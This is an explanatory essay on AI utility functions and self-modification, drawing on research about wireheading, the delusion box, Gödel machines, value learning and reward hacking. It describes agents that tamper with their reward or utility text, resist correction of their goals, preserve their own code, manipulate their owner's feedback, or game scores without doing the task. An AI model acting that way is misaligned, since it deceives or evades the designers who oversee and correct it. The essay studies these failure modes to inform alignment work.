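Suppose the program can now either make ten paperclips, or make none and rewrite its utility text to always return 1000.

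| Option | Paperclips | Value by the present function | Text afterwards | Value by that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | 10 | Return the number of paperclips | 10 |
| Rewrite the text | 0 | 0 | Return 1000 | 1000 |

A program that judges outcomes by its present utility function makes paperclips, while one that judges each outcome by whatever function text its memory will then contain rewrites that text. A program could also write 1000 into its record and leave the text alone. This scores 0 by both the present function and the text stored afterwards, but a program that maximises its record would choose it, although the record may stay at 1000 only until the text runs again and corrects it.

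The program that makes paperclips uses its utility text, as we use "snow is white" to talk about snow. It estimates how many paperclips there will be, a quantity defined without reference to the text. The program that rewrites the text mentions a text, under the description "the utility text in memory". Like Tarski's "the sentence printed in this paper on p. 347, l. 31", this description picks out whatever occupies a certain place, so it can refer to different texts in different outcomes. The two programs make the same choices as long as no option changes the memory, so a programmer who tests only such options cannot tell which program they have built.

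Perfect insight into its own code would not lead a program to adopt whichever possible utility function gives the highest values. The 10 and the 1000 in the table come from different functions, and nothing makes them comparable. Multiplying all the values of the paperclip function by a thousand would not change a single choice, but ten paperclips would then score 10,000. The present function gives the program no reason to prefer "return 1000". The program has such a reason only if its rule for choosing already mentions the future text.

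### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this distinction. In one example, a program that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug that lets it type a command changing the text of its utility function to "return 1". Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

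In their model, an agent acts in steps. Each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ that is also between 0 and 1. The value of an action is the expected value of

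(utility of this step) + γ × (value of the steps that follow).

The agents differ in how they fill in this formula:

- A hedonistic agent judges each step by the function it will have after that step.
- An ignorant agent judges every step by its present function. It calculates as if its present policy, the rule by which it now chooses actions, would go on choosing them, whatever it has changed in itself.
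- A realistic agent also judges every step by its present function, but it works out its later actions from the policy it will then have.

For example, suppose the utility of a step is the number of paperclips made in it, divided by 1000, and γ is 0.9. The agent can either make ten paperclips at every step and keep its utility function, or make ten now and adopt the function that gives 1 to everything, after which we assume it will stop making paperclips.

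| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Realistic | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The 0.1 is the sum 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.01 and so on. The hedonistic agent values the replacement at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which is 10. The realistic agent counts only the ten paperclips it makes before it stops, while the ignorant agent overlooks that it will stop.

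Everitt and his colleagues prove a theorem about each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal after any history, because no discounted sum can exceed 1/(1−γ) and this policy reaches that bound. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification, so it has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so. If a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by its initial utility function, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are equally good by that function.

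To see why, suppose a realistic agent considers adopting a policy that would make it act worse, as judged by its initial utility function, after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so adopting the policy has a lower expected value than keeping the old one. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore not make the change. The same argument applies at every later step.

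The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each action will do to it, that its utility function doesn't reward or punish self-modification as such, and that the environment doesn't react to self-modification. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually gets into, so the agent may adopt a policy that would behave terribly in a situation that never arises.

Everitt and his colleagues admit it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their initial utility function, since the agents' value formula measures exactly that. The more interesting result is that no optimal realistic policy makes a harmful change. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that a self-modifying agent will not change its utility function, but it allowed self-modification only for a strict gain in value. This rule keeps even an ignorant agent as it is, because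 the agent sees no gain in changing, though it might otherwise change at any moment.

The theorems show that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on its design, which qualifies Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to do so. A hedonistic agent is a competent maximiser, yet it discards its goal at the first opportunity. A realistic agent keeps its goal, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in the initial utility function.

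The model also needs names for policies, because an agent that can choose its next policy must have some way to refer to it. Policies cannot all serve as their own names. A policy responds to every possible history, and histories record which policies the agent chose before. If every policy could appear in a history, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, by the argument that shows a set always has more subsets than members. Some policies must therefore lack names. One of them might be the best, but adding a name for it gives the agent a new action and so changes which policies there are. Everitt and his colleagues show that one can always add a name for a policy that is still optimal afterwards.

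### How the Gödel machine refers to itself

An agent in this model knows what its changes will do, whereas the program described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber 2003) has to prove it. The program's whole state, including its code, is one string of bits, s. The machine's formal language can name any part of this string at any time. For example, s₇:₈₈(5555) names bits 7 to 88 at step 5555. This is again a name by place, but it includes a time, so it keeps the same reference when the machine rewrites itself. Some parts also have short names, such as x for the inputs, y for the outputs and p for the program.

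The initial program p contains one routine that interacts with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The axioms describe how the hardware works, what is known about the environment, which inputs count as reward, and the initial text of p. Like a sentence, a program cannot contain its own quotation, but it can contain a routine that prints its text, much as Quine's nine-word phrase describes the sentence in which it occurs. The description of p inside p is therefore not viciously circular.

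The utility function is u(s, Env), where Env is the state of the environment. It gives the expected sum of rewards from the present step until the end of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a rewriting program, called switchprog, together with a proof of this target theorem:

Running switchprog now has a higher utility than leaving p as it is.

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs switchprog, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher. The searcher can add lines to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it cannot insert a false step. If the machine leaves p as it is, the search continues and may find a better rewrite later, and the second half of the target theorem already includes the value of that chance. Schmidhuber concludes that an accepted rewrite is the best available, given the axioms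 and the machine's resources.

In the target theorem, the Gödel machine uses u and mentions p and switchprog. It may still replace the text of its utility function, for example with a version that runs faster. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's later remark that the machine rewrites its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one. A Gödel machine is therefore realistic in the sense of Everitt and his colleagues. It must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and its proofs about its later proofs are limited by Löb's theorem.

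One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms says that the total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 receive the input "11". He assumes here that only outside inputs can change these bits, so the machine cannot write "11" there itself, but it might get the environment to send it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study what happens when an agent can control its own inputs. They imagine a device, the delusion box, that sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent sends the box a program, which the box applies to the next observation before passing it on. The paper gives semi-formal arguments about which agents would use the box to deceive themselves.

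A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that is part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1. It does this even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Suppose it assigns probability q to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without using it. Its expected reward is at least q if it tries the box and at most qr + (1−q) if it doesn't, even if a world without a box would give the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once q exceeds 1/(2−r). If r is one half, this threshold is two thirds.

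Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. The first has a goal that its designers define by what it observes, so it uses the box to feed itself the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal. The second seeks correct predictions, so it has the box produce observations that are easy to predict. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

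The box becomes more dangerous when the environment can also change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau work out a simple case in which the reward-seeking agent gets full reward from the box for as long as its original code keeps running. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

None of this requires the agent to rewrite its utility text or its record. The reward-seeking agent's text is "return the reward in the latest observation", and the box is the best option by that function. Judging the future by the present function therefore does not keep the agent from using the box. Everitt and his colleagues say that their theorem does not cover changes to what the agent perceives, and Ring and Orseau likewise note that a Gödel machine could still use the box.

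The trouble is with what the function is about. "There are ten paperclips" is about paperclips, and "The camera shows ten paperclips" is about a picture. A designer who wants paperclips and writes a function of camera images has given the program a sign of the thing instead of the thing. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on a model of the environment that the agent builds from its observations. In an accurate model, a picture of paperclips is only a picture, so showing it to the camera gains nothing. His later note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the model has to be accurate, but adds that a bad model leads to much simpler disasters. If he took a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. (Wireheading is the usual name for tampering with the source of one's own reward.)

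### Pointing at a value nobody can write down

A utility function that counts paperclips is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that measures how good an outcome is for people. A program might have to learn it. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes giving the program many candidate utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given everything the program has done and observed. The program judges a possible future by averaging the values the candidates assign to it, weighted by these probabilities.

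*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich to your workplace or your home, depending on where you are. Suppose we built the drone to value delivery to your workplace, and to replace this utility function with another if it finds that you are at home. A realistic drone would count the replacement as a loss by its present function, so it would prefer not to find out where you are. Everitt and his colleagues point out that realistic agents have an incentive to stop learning if learning replaces their function in this way. Dewey's rule avoids the problem by keeping one standard throughout, which already specifies how to value each delivery given each possible discovery. The drone therefore has no reason to avoid learning where you are.

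But the old problem can return through the rule that sets the probabilities. Suppose a program can make ten paperclips or fifty staples, and assigns probability 0.9 to its owner wanting paperclips. Making paperclips has an expected utility of 9, and making staples 5. Now suppose the program can trick the owner into pressing a button marked "staples". If the rule responds by giving staples a probability of 0.9, tricking the owner and then making staples has an expected utility of 45. To prevent this, the rule must distinguish a press that the program caused from one that shows what the owner wants. One proposal requires that the program's actions not shift its beliefs about the true utility function.

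Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides designs according to how they handle such problems. Standard reinforcement learners predict the output of the system that rewards them and try to make it high, so they have an incentive to tamper with that system. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because it has a clean solution, in which the agent judges plans with its present evaluation system instead of predicting that system's output. This is the difference between using a utility text and mentioning it, as Demski has noted. The hard problem arises when the evaluation refers to people, for example through "how much the human likes the plan", because an agent can often manipulate what people like. Approval-directed agents, which choose each action by how much a human would approve of it, avoid some of this but may plan less well.

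Demski then asks how to use examples to teach a program to build bridges. If the program learns to recognise bridge-building in camera images, it can meet its goal by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. We can add that trick to the examples as something we don't want, but we cannot foresee every such trick. As with Hibbard's agents, it is better to let the program first learn a model of the world and then learn which states of the model count as building a bridge.

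People had to label the examples, so one hypothesis that fits them is that "building a bridge" means whatever people labelled that way for this system. This hypothesis fits every label, including any mistakes, so it is always at least as accurate as the intended one. More negative examples do not help, because refuting the hypothesis would require an example that people both did and did not label as a bridge. Demski suggests asking people to judge invented examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. The program would then have to explain its model of the world in terms that people understand, which is itself a large problem.

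Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar result for an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations. If we send it a reward because something in the world pleases us, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased us. No observation can refute this, and they write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

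A program that uses quotation marks to distinguish a message from the state of the world the message describes still lacks evidence about which of the two its designers care about. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' result has this problem, so it needs more information or different assumptions rather than a better notation.

### Utilities that depend on themselves

If a program's utility depends on what people would decide, and their decisions depend on what the program does, the utility may depend on itself. Suppose a program values whatever an imaginary ideal society would choose, and that society runs a simulation of the program to help it decide. The program then has some influence over the standard it uses to judge its own actions.

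The simplest cases involve a single number v between 0 and 1. Let a utility text require that

v = 1 − v.

This has exactly one solution, ½. Now change the requirement to

v is 1 if v is below ½, and 0 otherwise.

If v is below ½, it has to be 1, which is not below ½. If v is ½ or more, it has to be 0, which is below ½. So there is no solution.

The second condition has the same structure as the liar. If we read "v is 1" as "L is true" and "v is below ½" as "L is not true", the condition becomes "L is true if and only if L is not true". The condition v = 1 − v corresponds to a liar in a logic with degrees of truth, where the negation of a sentence that is true to degree v is true to degree 1 − v. That liar can be half true, but this avoids the paradox only as long as the language cannot express a sharp test. "This sentence is not true to degree 1" corresponds to "v is 1 if v is below 1, and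 0 otherwise", which again has no solution.

A graph shows what guarantees a solution. The condition can be written as v = f(v), where f maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself. A solution is a point where the graph of f meets the diagonal, the line on which both coordinates are equal. The graph is on or above the diagonal at 0 and on or below it at 1, so if f has no jumps, the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. The function 1 − v does so at ½, but the function in the second condition jumps from 1 to 0 there and never meets the diagonal.

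We can repair the second condition by replacing the jump with a steep slope. Let f be 1 up to 0.49, fall in a straight line to 0 at 0.51, and stay at 0 from then on. Then ½ is a solution, but the utility text can no longer test exactly whether v is below ½. Christiano and his co-authors accepted a similar loss when they gave a program access to its own probabilities only to within an interval. Their proof used Kakutani's theorem, a more general result about when such solutions exist.

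Even if f has no jumps, v = f(v) may have more than one solution. Every number satisfies v = v, for example, and nothing determines which to choose, just as nothing determines whether "This sentence is true" is true. There is exactly one solution if f multiplies the distance between any two numbers by at most some fixed factor below 1. We can then find it by starting with any number and applying f repeatedly. This method fails for v = 1 − v, because 0.3 leads to 0.7 and 0.7 leads back to 0.3, just as guesses about the liar alternate between true and false in the revision theory.

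Discounting provides such a factor. The agent that makes ten paperclips at every step is in the same situation after each step as before it, so its value v satisfies

v = 0.01 + 0.9v.

The only solution is 0.1, the number in the table above. The value is defined in terms of itself, but this is harmless because each further round of self-reference counts only nine tenths as much as the one before. Without the discount, the equation would be v = 0.01 + v, which has no solution.

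Agents that care about each other raise the same question. Suppose Ann has ten paperclips and Ben has four, and each counts their own paperclips plus half of the other's utility. Then Ann's utility is 16 and Ben's is 12, since 16 = 10 + 6 and 12 = 4 + 8. If each instead counts the other's utility in full, Ann's would have to be 10 more than Ben's and Ben's 4 more than Ann's, which is impossible. Each utility function is sensibly written on its own, just as Max and Agnes each made an unremarkable claim about the other.

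The comparison with the liar is limited, though, because we cannot simply give up the word "true", whereas we can accept that some utility texts don't define a function. The condition with the jump is closer to Quine's barber, because it shows that there is no such utility and the designer has to write something else. A paradox like the liar's would return only if we insisted on a single evaluator that gives a value to every text, including texts that apply the evaluator to themselves. A real machine that ran such a text would loop forever and return nothing, like the liar in Lisp.

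The condition is also different from a command. In many programming languages, running the line "v = 1 − v" makes the machine replace the number stored under v. If the record is 0.3, the line changes it to 0.7. This is not circular, because the old and new records belong to different times.

### Whose mistake it is

It is tempting to say that a program that rewrites its utility text has confused a quotation with its referent. But consider the reasoning of a program that maximises its record:

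1. If I write 1000 into the record, the record will be 1000.
2. No other option leads to a higher record.
3. I choose the option that leads to the highest record.
4. So I write 1000 into the record.

Every step is correct. The program may also know that it will make no paperclips. Ring and Orseau similarly say that an agent that takes such a shortcut is "just doing its job" from its own perspective. In the argument about Venus, by contrast, somebody drew a false conclusion about what Mary believes.

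The mistake may still be there, in the reasoning of the person who built the program:

1. The program chooses the option that leads to the highest record.
2. The record = the number of paperclips.
3. So the program chooses the option that leads to the most paperclips.

Line 1 is about outcomes that the program is only considering, and in some of those the record and the number of paperclips differ, even if line 2 has been true at every moment so far. We can therefore replace one term with the other when describing the present machine, but not when describing how it compares its options. Substituting "nine" for "the number of planets" can fail in the same way. A designer who distinguishes the function from the record will not infer line 3.

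The program's predictions show whether it is also confused. If it predicts no paperclips after the rewrite and rewrites anyway, it has made no error of fact or logic, and only its goal differs from the one its designer had in mind. If it predicts a thousand paperclips because the new text will return 1000, it has mistaken a fact about a text for a fact about paperclips. The second program would be easier to correct because new information could reveal its mistake, whereas no information about paperclips would change the first program's choice.

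A designer who is not confused may also build a program that pursues a record. If they cannot express the real goal, they may knowingly choose a measurable substitute and hope that pursuing it will also achieve the goal.

We need a model to evaluate an outcome, as we need a sentence to talk about snow, but it does not follow that we are evaluating the model. A sceptic might reply that every program and every person can only maximise something internal, because we judge outcomes by the models in our heads. In one thought experiment, you must choose between two futures, and you will forget having chosen. In the first, your sister lives happily on Mars but you never hear from her again. In the second, she dies, and a chatbot sends you cheerful messages in her name. Many people would choose the first, although the second promises them more pleasant experiences. The sceptic can say that they choose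 it because the thought of her death is painful now. That may be true, but the thought is painful because it is about her.

### Models without a utility text

Most current AI systems have no utility text that anyone could read. Developers train a neural network by giving it tasks, scoring its answers, and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring code and the scores are outside the network. After training, nobody can find where the network's goal is written, or even be sure that it has a utility function. The theorem about realistic agents assumes an explicit utility function, so it does not apply directly to such systems.

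Researchers disagree about whether training by reward makes a network pursue reward. Some argue that it need not, because a reward strengthens whatever led to it, and a network that comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training might go on valuing them. Others reply that training cannot discourage a network from pursuing the reward itself, since a network that does so scores at least as well as any other. The two claims are compatible, because the first is about which goals training tends to produce and the second is about which goals it can remove.

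The designer's side of the distinction carries over with little change. The task developers intend corresponds to the function, the code that scores it to the text, and the resulting score to the record. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 confirms that a high score does not always mean the model did the intended task. One example is the June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. Anyone who infers from a high score that the model did the intended task is substituting one term for another, as the builder of the paperclip program did.

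We also can't infer that a model has the score as its goal just because it gets a high score without doing the task. It may have learned a habit that used to work, or it may have misunderstood the instructions. To find out, we have to look at situations where the habit, the score and the task would each lead to a different action, because when all three lead to the same action, we can't tell which one the model is following.
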